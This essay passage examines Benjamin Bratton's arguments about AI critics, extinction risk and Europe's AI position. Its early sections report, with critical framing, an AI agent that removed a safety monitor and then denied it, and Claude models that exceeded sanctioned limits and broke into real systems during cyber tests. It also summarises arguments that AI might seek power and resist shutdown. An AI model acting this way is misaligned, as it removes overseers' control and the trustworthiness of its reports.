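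Much alignment research has even less to do with universal values. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests its case about misalignment on eight claims, which address questions such as whether models hide dangerous abilities, whether training has produced harmful tendencies that nobody has noticed, and whether monitoring would catch a model that deliberately did poor work. Researchers can study these questions without a theory of the good life.

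Chatbots can indeed be obsequious, but alignment researchers also regard this as a fault. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company asks for "good judgment" in situations that a model's instructions don't address, within the limits of human intent and oversight. A passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* warns against a model that only follows instructions literally or "optimizes for immediate approval", and equally against one that privately decides what someone really wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, for example, the model may mention that they might regret it, but it should not treat its guess about how they will feel later as their decision.

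This is far from a mirror, but it is also only an aspiration. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

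That agent was not obsequious, and neither was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had left internet access on, and the model ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations.

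In four other incidents, an evaluator told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. The incidents are rare by that count, but the models were also wrong about being in a simulation. In its new Spec, OpenAI instructs its models to treat side effects as real even if a task looks like a simulation.

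Part of Bratton's objection still holds, because OpenAI writes the Spec and sets its boundaries, so a company decides which human intentions count when they conflict. The arrangement also keeps people permanently in charge, while Bratton wants culture and AI to adjust to each other. The incidents are a reason for caution about his proposal, because adjusting to a system would be unwise before anyone can tell when it is hiding something.

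### Two kinds of depression

Some people in AI Depression believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will probably destroy humanity. Bratton calls them "doomers", a name some of them use proudly. He thinks they compete to describe the most extreme outcome and take satisfaction in it. He mentions their jokes about Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from 2010 in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help create it. He adds that doom appeals to people in the AI industry because being in charge of a technology that might end the world would make them very important.

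Vanity may well explain why some people find the idea attractive, but it is not evidence about the risk, since an engineer who enjoys feeling important could still be building something dangerous. The same suspicion would apply to optimists, who get to feel important for saving the world.

Bratton finds another kind of depression in law, government and the liberal arts. His examples include The Atlantic, the left-wing technology magazine Logic(s), Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the think tank RAND. He says these institutions see AI as a threat to their own role of supervising and narrating society, and imagine themselves as underdogs when they may be the establishment. He quotes none of them, and the list is odd. In 2024, RAND researchers published a long report recommending how AI companies can protect their models from theft at each level of threat, which counts as Bargaining in Bratton's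 scheme. He has a fair point about status, since a Harvard Law School professor is not obviously less powerful than a programmer in California. But a powerful institution can still be right about a threat to the public.

Bratton's most interesting observation is that the same person, blog or audience will often welcome the news that AI is about to transcend humanity, then applaud even harder when the promise turns into a prediction of doom. He compares these swings between salvation and apocalypse to manic depression.

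Bostrom's 2002 paper supports the observation. He hoped that people would become "posthuman", with far greater abilities and longer lives, and he defined an existential risk as one that could annihilate intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He also considered whether an eighty-year delay in reaching that future would be an existential disaster for people alive today, most of whom would die first. His argument includes both salvation and catastrophe, but this needn't be a mood disorder. A technology powerful enough to cure most diseases could plausibly also do enormous harm, so the two expectations tend to rise together.

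### What Bostrom wrote about probability

Bratton says that Bostrom and his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute originally focused on low-probability catastrophes, and that later doomers treated runaway superintelligence as inevitable. The first claim conflicts with Bostrom's 2002 paper, where he wrote that putting the chance of an existential disaster below 25% "would be misguided" and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. In a later article on the website of the IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, he repeated the figure and cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of more than 30% for human extinction within five hundred years.

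The 25% covers every kind of existential disaster, including nuclear war and engineered viruses. Bostrom gave no separate number for AI, but he tentatively ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among possible causes of sudden extinction, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. Bratton's impression may come from Bostrom's discussion of some remote dangers, such as asteroids, and his argument that even a 1% chance of existential disaster would deserve serious attention. One percent of eight billion people is 80 million, so an argument based on the size of the stakes doesn't require a high probability.

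Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) did move AI to the center. He argued that an AI could be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal, and that acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful for most goals. He thought existential catastrophe was a plausible default outcome if such a system gained a decisive lead over everyone else. Neither work presents doom as predetermined, and most of *Superintelligence* is about how to prevent it. Bostrom also warned in the preface that many of his points were probably wrong.

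Bratton suspects that runaway superintelligence came to seem inescapable because it was already familiar from popular discussion. He credits this familiarity to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who for years had combined observations about converging technologies with an almost religious hope of transcendence. In 2002, Bostrom had worried about a similar "good-story bias", which may lead people to overrate the chance of futures that make good films. But he drew the opposite lesson, that people may underrate the chance of a sudden extinction with no survivors, because it would be no fun to watch and human heroes usually beat the robots in films.

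### The current case for extinction risk

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the argument with unusual clarity in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided it into six steps and gave each a probability, on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

1. By 2070, people can build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science and hacking (65%).
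2. They have strong incentives to do so (80%).
3. It is much harder to build such systems safely than to build ones that seek power in unintended ways but still look worth using (40%).
4. Some systems do seek power in ways that cause great damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until they permanently disempower nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these gives about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. AI progress since then mostly affects the first two steps. Treating both as certain and keeping his other numbers gives 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%. This includes outcomes in which people survive without any power, so the chance of literal extinction would be lower.

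The middle steps are the most contested. The incidents with Claude and with OpenAI's agent show that developers can't yet reliably keep models within the limits they set. The incidents don't show that the models want power, and a system that breaks into a website to finish a test is very far from one that could overpower humanity. A believer in the risk would answer that the failures matter because the systems are improving quickly, and AI is now speeding up that improvement. One fact Calvin raised with Amodei is that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks.

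The Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate in September 2026 of more than 10% for human extinction within a decade. He also judged current models to be low-risk. Bratton's picture of people for whom "to entertain hope is for dupes" doesn't fit this view, which is neither certain nor despairing. His picture fits Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares somewhat better. They argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, but they wrote the book to persuade governments to stop such development, which would be pointless if they thought it inevitable.

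METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shares Hubinger's view of the present. Anthropic had claimed that catastrophic risk from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026, up from its earlier rating of "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. Limited capability becomes a weaker reason for reassurance as the models improve. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

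In November, METR again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought these models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold for automating AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. These redactions support Bratton's doubts about political control better than anything in his essay does, because legislators can't easily govern work they aren't allowed to read about.

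### Does machine intelligence "suggest our extinction"?

Bratton writes that advanced machine intelligence "does not suggest our extinction", either as a dignified surrender or as a helpless death. He says this while discussing James Lovelock's last book, right after writing that the Copernican trauma of AI doesn't mean humans are irrelevant, replaceable or at war with their creations. He gives no separate argument for the claim. He doesn't discuss what goals an AI might have, whether people could correct them, or what would happen if they couldn't.

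On the most charitable reading, Bratton is talking only about what AI reveals. His claim is then true, because learning that intelligence isn't unique to humans no more implies that humans will die out than Copernicus's discovery did. But it doesn't answer the doomers, who fear what the machines will do.

Bratton does briefly consider AI's effects. He imagines AI making people so rich that they have few children, leaving a quieter planet with about two billion mostly elderly people and many empty houses, and he says that whether this is utopia or dystopia depends on the beholder. He also makes a good argument that believing in a predetermined future is not rational, even if despair would be a rational response to one. This argument counts against predictions that AI is sure to kill everyone, but not against Hubinger's estimate of 10%.

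Bratton's case against Bargaining creates a further difficulty. He argues that policy can't be relied on to steer AI because nobody understands what its impacts will be or, in the deepest sense, what it is. If people understand AI that poorly, he can't rule out extinction either.

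## Replies to the essay and the 2025 dispute over AI's critics

Bratton's 2024 essay drew few published replies, and the people who responded mostly agreed with him. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, wrote in July 2024 that he completely agreed with Bratton about what AI reveals. He had made the same point before, but he called it a "revolution" and thought "trauma" was the wrong word. The difference matters because people can go through a revolution in their ideas without grieving, in which case there is no reason to sort their opinions by stages of grief.

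The futurist Mark van Rijmenam summarized Bratton's stages on his website under the headline "From Denial to Acceptance", without disputing any of them. He described Acceptance as finding ways to coexist with AI. Even a friendly reader thus took the list for a path to maturity, despite Bratton's disclaimers. Van Rijmenam also left out Non-Grief. *Five Stages of AI Grief* (Patheos, 2026), by the biblical scholar James McGrath, applies Kübler-Ross's stages to university teachers faced with chatbots. It does not mention Bratton and was probably not a response to him.

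In July 2026, the Italian writer and artist Francesco D'Isa published a more substantial response, "The End of Algorithmic Denialism", in The Philosophical Salon. He urged readers to leave what Bratton calls the first stage of grief. His main target is *The AI Con* (2025), in which Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue that the AI industry is a fraud. D'Isa objects that they call the tools useless while documenting translators and illustrators who lost work to them. If the output were garbage, he writes, "literally nobody would want it". That goes too far, since poor work can sell if it is cheap. He is more persuasive when he points out that many users regularly select and correct what a model produces. That would be a waste of time if, as he says Bender claimed in a 2024 lecture, its answers were right only by chance.

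D'Isa wants people to leave denial so that they can argue about who controls AI. He calls for public and open-source models, international rules on military use, disclosure of energy consumption, taxes on technology companies and protection for workers. Most of this would count as Bargaining in Bratton's scheme, so D'Isa, one of the few writers to take up that scheme, moved from one stage Bratton rejects to another. This is reasonable, because who owns AI is an obvious question once someone accepts that it works.

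Neither Marcus nor Crawford appears to have replied to the 2024 essay in print, nor does anyone on LessWrong, the main online forum for people worried about AI risk. Bratton drew sharper criticism in 2015, when a writer in the journal boundary 2 answered his "Outing A.I." within days. The writer accused AI's champions of covering for its failure by appealing to another idea from science fiction, contact with aliens. That charge has aged badly because AI is no longer failing.

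### Motives and refutations

Even if Bratton is right that a critic of AI is grieving, it doesn't follow that the critic is wrong. Drawing that conclusion would be the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a belief because of where it came from. For example, if a man thinks his house is on fire because he is anxious, his anxiety doesn't show that there is no fire.

Bratton says he offers "mere typology", but that doesn't avoid this problem, because he also finds "neurosis and self-deception" in every stage. Someone who only wanted to classify opinions about AI could do it by their content, without asking what the people who hold them are hiding from themselves.

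Motives have some bearing on how far to take people's word. If a person would believe something whether or not it were true, their belief is no evidence for it. An AI company's assurance that its product is safe therefore deserves little weight, and so does a threatened illustrator's assurance that the product is useless. But motives stop mattering once people offer an argument or a measurement that others can check.

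By this test, Bratton's record is mixed. His argument against Crawford's slogan does not depend on his remarks about her politics, and he gives a reason to doubt that governments can control AI. But he offers little against people who fear extinction beyond remarks about their vanity and mood swings. His scheme is also hard to dispute, because he can assign anyone who objects to the Anger stage. A reader could just as easily assign Bratton to Denial, since he ends the essay by saying he does not feel grief.

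### The Venice panel and the Critique Industry

In *Is European AI A Lost Cause?*, published in September 2025, Bratton went from describing AI's critics to blaming them for Europe's weakness in technology. The piece grew out of a debate in Venice on May 10, 2025, at a one-day summit during the Architecture Biennale. TBA21 (2025), the art foundation behind the venue, announced the summit as a meeting about Europe's digital, ecological and cultural infrastructure. Francesca Bria, an Italian adviser on digital policy, organized it with the cultural researcher José Luis de Vicente. She also started EuroStack, a plan for Europe to have its own chips, networks, cloud computing, software and AI.

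Bratton shared the stage with Crawford, the technology writer Evgeny Morozov and the architect Marina Otero Verzier. By Bratton's account, he ended up the only one arguing that Europe should build AI. He says Morozov wanted this only on terms resembling Cybersyn, an unfinished project to manage Chile's economy by computer under the socialist president Salvador Allende. Crawford told Europeans either to accept American dominance or to refuse AI. Otero Verzier described her part in campaigns against data centers in Chile and, partly in jest, called her position "communism". None of the three appears to have answered him in print.

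Bratton complains that a panel on how to build the EuroStack produced only reasons not to. But Nuda Paper's *Venice Architecture Biennale Diary*, written by someone who was in the audience, gives the debate's title as "Post-Extractivist Ecologies: Alternative Futures for Data Centers and AI Infrastructures", so a speaker who talked about the drawbacks of data centers was keeping to the subject. Otero Verzier has also joined in more constructive work. Ars Electronica's program lists her as a speaker at *Dual-Use / Dual Futures*, a session on rebuilding European technology with the EuroStack as a foundation.

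Bratton is equally hard on *Calculating Empires*, a 24-meter diagram by Crawford and the artist Vladan Joler that won a Silver Lion at the Biennale. He says it confuses correlation with causation by drawing arrows from a phone to a copper mine and from a data center to the police. The organizers' description, La Biennale di Venezia's *Calculating Empires* (2025), calls the work a "visual manifesto", so judging it as a scientific chart is a little unfair. But according to that description, the work is also meant to show how forces such as colonialism and militarization "still subjugate" people, which arrows can't establish.

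Bratton calls people like his fellow panelists the Critique Industry. He says they "monopolized both academia and public discourse" and persuaded Europe to delay, so that talented people left and American and Chinese platforms filled the gap. He illustrates the charge with a chart of hostile descriptions of AI by about thirty writers. He dismisses much of this writing as "Vibe Theory", meaning elite anxiety passing for political resistance.

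Much of this carries over from the 2024 essay, including the charge of Lysenkoism and the complaint that critics call AI fake and dangerous at once. The claim that critics have held back a whole continent is new. So is Bratton's advice that Europe concentrate less on building copies of existing models and more on diffusion, meaning that everyone gets to use AI for what matters to them. In his undated satire *The Myth of Blurope*, Bratton imagines the alternative, a Europe that keeps its data out of the leading AI models and so goes unrepresented in them.

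Bratton also seems to have changed his mind about politics. In 2024 he doubted that governments could steer AI, and in 2025 he wrote that regulation and public argument had stifled AI across Europe. The two views are compatible if politics can decide where people build AI but not whether it develops. He does write that the "planetary evolution" of these technologies may not conform to European laws.

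### Germany's reactors

Bratton's main evidence that criticism can do this much damage comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s, protests by some 30,000 people stopped a planned reactor at Wyhl in West Germany. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, 120,000 people marched in Bonn. Germany eventually closed all its reactors, while France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. By Bratton's figures, Germany now emits seven times as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity as France, and coal causes about 5,500 excess deaths a year in Germany, compared with about 1,000 in France. He concludes that German policy inflicts "the equivalent of 1.25 Chernobyls per year", using the World Health Organization's 2005 estimate of roughly 4,000 deaths from the Chernobyl disaster.

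Bratton's arithmetic is slightly off. Dividing 5,500 by 4,000 gives about 1.4, and counting only the deaths above the French level gives about 1.1. More seriously, he attributes every German coal death to the closure of the reactors. Germany burned a lot of coal before it closed them, so he should count only the deaths that open reactors would have prevented. If they had replaced half the coal, for example, they would have prevented 2,750 deaths a year, or about 0.7 Chernobyls. The 4,000 figure for Chernobyl was also a projection of eventual deaths among the most heavily exposed people, so the full toll may be higher. Even with these corrections, Bratton has a good case that Germany gave up a safer source of power while it was still burning coal.

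The later steps of his argument are weaker. He says that closing reactors made Germany depend on Russian oil and gas, that this contributed to stagnation, and that stagnation helped the far right. But Germany used much of the gas to heat homes and run factories, which reactors would not have done directly, and the far right has also grown in France.

The comparison with AI has a different problem, which is that AI's academic critics have no mass movement like the German campaign behind them. That campaign produced a party, the Greens, which entered the federal government. Even then, the conservative chancellor Angela Merkel set the final timetable in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster in Japan. France also had well-known intellectuals who were hostile to technology, such as Jacques Ellul, but it built reactors anyway.

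Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and media researcher, responded to the nuclear argument on his site Cybernetic Forests. He wrote that Europe has 180 nuclear plants, with eight more on the way, and that public debate led to better safety testing. The figure must refer to reactors, since one plant often has several, and a total for Europe doesn't address the point about Germany.

### Other explanations for Europe's weakness

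Noema published Bratton's essay together with a reply by Bria. In *AI Acceleration Vs. Precaution*, Noema's editor, Nathan Gardels, explains that the magazine had invited both of them. He admits the exchange was more polemical than usual and declines to pick a winner.

Francesca Bria, in *Reclaiming Europe's Digital Sovereignty*, blames economic policy. For three decades, she argues, European governments practiced austerity, restricted state aid and rejected industrial policy. Meanwhile, the United States paid for the research behind the internet, GPS and touchscreens, and the Pentagon was a guaranteed customer for new companies. European competition policy prevented large European firms from forming but did not stop American ones from dominating. As a result, she writes, Europeans own 4% of the world's cloud infrastructure. She also points to the CLOUD Act, an American law that lets US agencies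 demand data from American companies, even data stored in Europe.

Bria thinks the problem with European regulation is weak enforcement. The AI Now Institute's *Situating the Current Political Moment* likewise describes a Europe that has "failed to meaningfully intervene" in a concentrated industry, despite numerous lawsuits and court rulings. Raluca Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, agrees with Bria that Europe needs more investment and its own infrastructure, and warns that deregulation could erode democratic oversight. Bria also asks why the Trump administration threatened sanctions over European rules if they were so ineffective. The threats suggest that the rules burden American companies, but they don't show that the rules help European ones.

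Bria and Bratton misread each other in places. She says he sees Europe as "consumer, not builder", although he wrote that Europe should build AI. He warns that pursuing sovereignty can lead to dreams of a phone made only from European minerals, but she wants partnerships with countries such as India, Brazil and Japan. She exaggerates when she says Europeans "depend entirely" on three American cloud companies, because she lists several European ones herself. They agree that Europe relies too much on foreign platforms, but Bria thinks that spreading the use of AI without owning the infrastructure is only "the efficient distribution of dependency".

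Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* supports Bratton on this point. Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea became rich by adopting foreign technology, while Mexico, Argentina and Brazil lost decades trying to replace imports with their own products. But Taiwan and South Korea also spent heavily on their own industries, so Bria could use them as examples too. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two best models, and European customers had no say. This strengthened Bria's warning that one order from Washington could cut Europeans off.

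Salvaggio thinks pay and taxes explain why engineers leave Europe. In his reply on Cybernetic Forests, he writes that 3.4% of Europe's trained technology workers go to the United States, where they can earn much more and pay 7% to 10% less in tax. People from Britain, Germany and Ukraine together make up only about 2% of Silicon Valley's technology workers. About 3.5 million Europeans work in technology, which he says is seven times as many as in 2015. That would mean half a million in 2015, but Europe had several million computer specialists then, so he must be counting a narrower group, such as employees of technology companies.

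These figures make pay a plausible explanation for most of the emigration, but they don't measure the effect of criticism. A small number of emigrants could include many of the people most able to start an important company, and employment might have grown even faster in a friendlier climate. Salvaggio concedes that regulation drives some companies abroad. He also says that critics have little power, but if arguments between critics and builders produce useful compromises, as he claims, then critics have some power. He says "We go slow," accepting that this may take time.

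Both replies also attack Bratton's motives. Salvaggio notes that the Berggruen Institute, which backs Antikythera and Noema, also hosted Bratton's exhibition in Venice, and he suggests that this "monoculture" has isolated him. Bria writes that critics who dismiss worries about bias and surveillance as extremism "reveal their own allegiance" to oligarchic control. These remarks are no better as refutations than Bratton's remarks about his opponents' status, since Berggruen's funding, for example, has no effect on how many people German coal kills.

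It is also doubtful that Bratton is isolated from his critics. The Berggruen Institute's *The Next Earth* advertised a symposium with MIT's architecture school on the day of the Venice debate and listed him among the speakers. He then argued in public with three of his opponents, and the magazine Berggruen pays for gave Bria space to answer him. His funding and his visiting post at Google are reasons to check his claims carefully, and some of his figures needed checking.

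### Does criticism slow building?

Bratton and his opponents disagree most over whether criticism of AI measurably slows the people who would build it. Bratton mentions an estimate, by economists he doesn't name, that EU regulation will reduce AI investment by 20% over four years. This is a forecast about the effect of laws, which many people besides the critics helped write. By December 2026 the EU had also postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems, so nobody could yet have observed their full effect.

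Bratton's best evidence that criticism slows construction is Otero Verzier's success against data centers in Chile, outside Europe. But that success came from organized campaigns against particular buildings, which are quite different from published essays. He also writes that it is hard to "gaslight" the 800 million people who were using ChatGPT every week by August 2025. If critics couldn't keep so many people away from AI, their hold on the public must be weaker than he says. Many of the critics he lists, including Bender, Timnit Gebru, Ruha Benjamin and Safiya Noble, work in the United States, so if their writing paralyzed builders, American companies should have suffered first.

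A fair test would compare places with the same laws, such as EU member states, which are all subject to the AI Act. If Bratton is right, states where public debate is more hostile to AI should have fewer AI companies and slower adoption than equally rich ones, after allowing for differences in pay and investment. Researchers could also ask engineers why they left, and check whether the people who drafted the Act relied on the critics Bratton names. On Bria's account, European companies will grow once governments invest in them and buy from them, even if hostile essays keep appearing. If Salvaggio is right, better pay would keep engineers at home even if the criticism continued.

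Nobody in the dispute offers evidence of this kind. Judging by the evidence they do offer, money explains Europe's position better than criticism does. Criticism can still slow particular projects when it leads to laws or organized protest.

### The argument in 2026

Bratton does not appear to have published a reply to Bria or Salvaggio. The open, decentralized AI he argued for in 2026 is close to what Bria and D'Isa want, but the dispute over Europe has continued. In July, EuroStack (2026) responded to a Foreign Policy article headlined "Europe Will Never Be an AI Superpower" by attacking "AI maximalists" for recommending that Europe resign itself to being a "tech vassal and colony".

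In *The left is missing out on AI*, Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) makes a charge much like Bratton's, that the left has decided to hate, mock and ignore AI all at once. But Bratton thinks AI's critics have too much influence, while Kagan-Kans thinks the left has ceded the debate to the right.

*Things I Read About AI in 2026* (Salvaggio, December 2026) welcomed Pope Leo XIV's encyclical for recognizing AI as a tool for consolidating power. It also accused AI companies of raising their valuations with tales of a product that could destroy all life on Earth. The two opponents both suspect doomers' motives, but a warning can be correct even if it raises a company's valuation.

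Salvaggio's review also shows that the critics differ among themselves more than Bratton's phrase "Critique Industry" suggests. He reports that Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", now says that ChatGPT and Claude were never stochastic parrots. Bender compares the output of such systems to papier-mâché made from their training data. Salvaggio defends the 2021 paper against what he considers bad-faith readings, and mentions that Bender has criticized his views on the subject.
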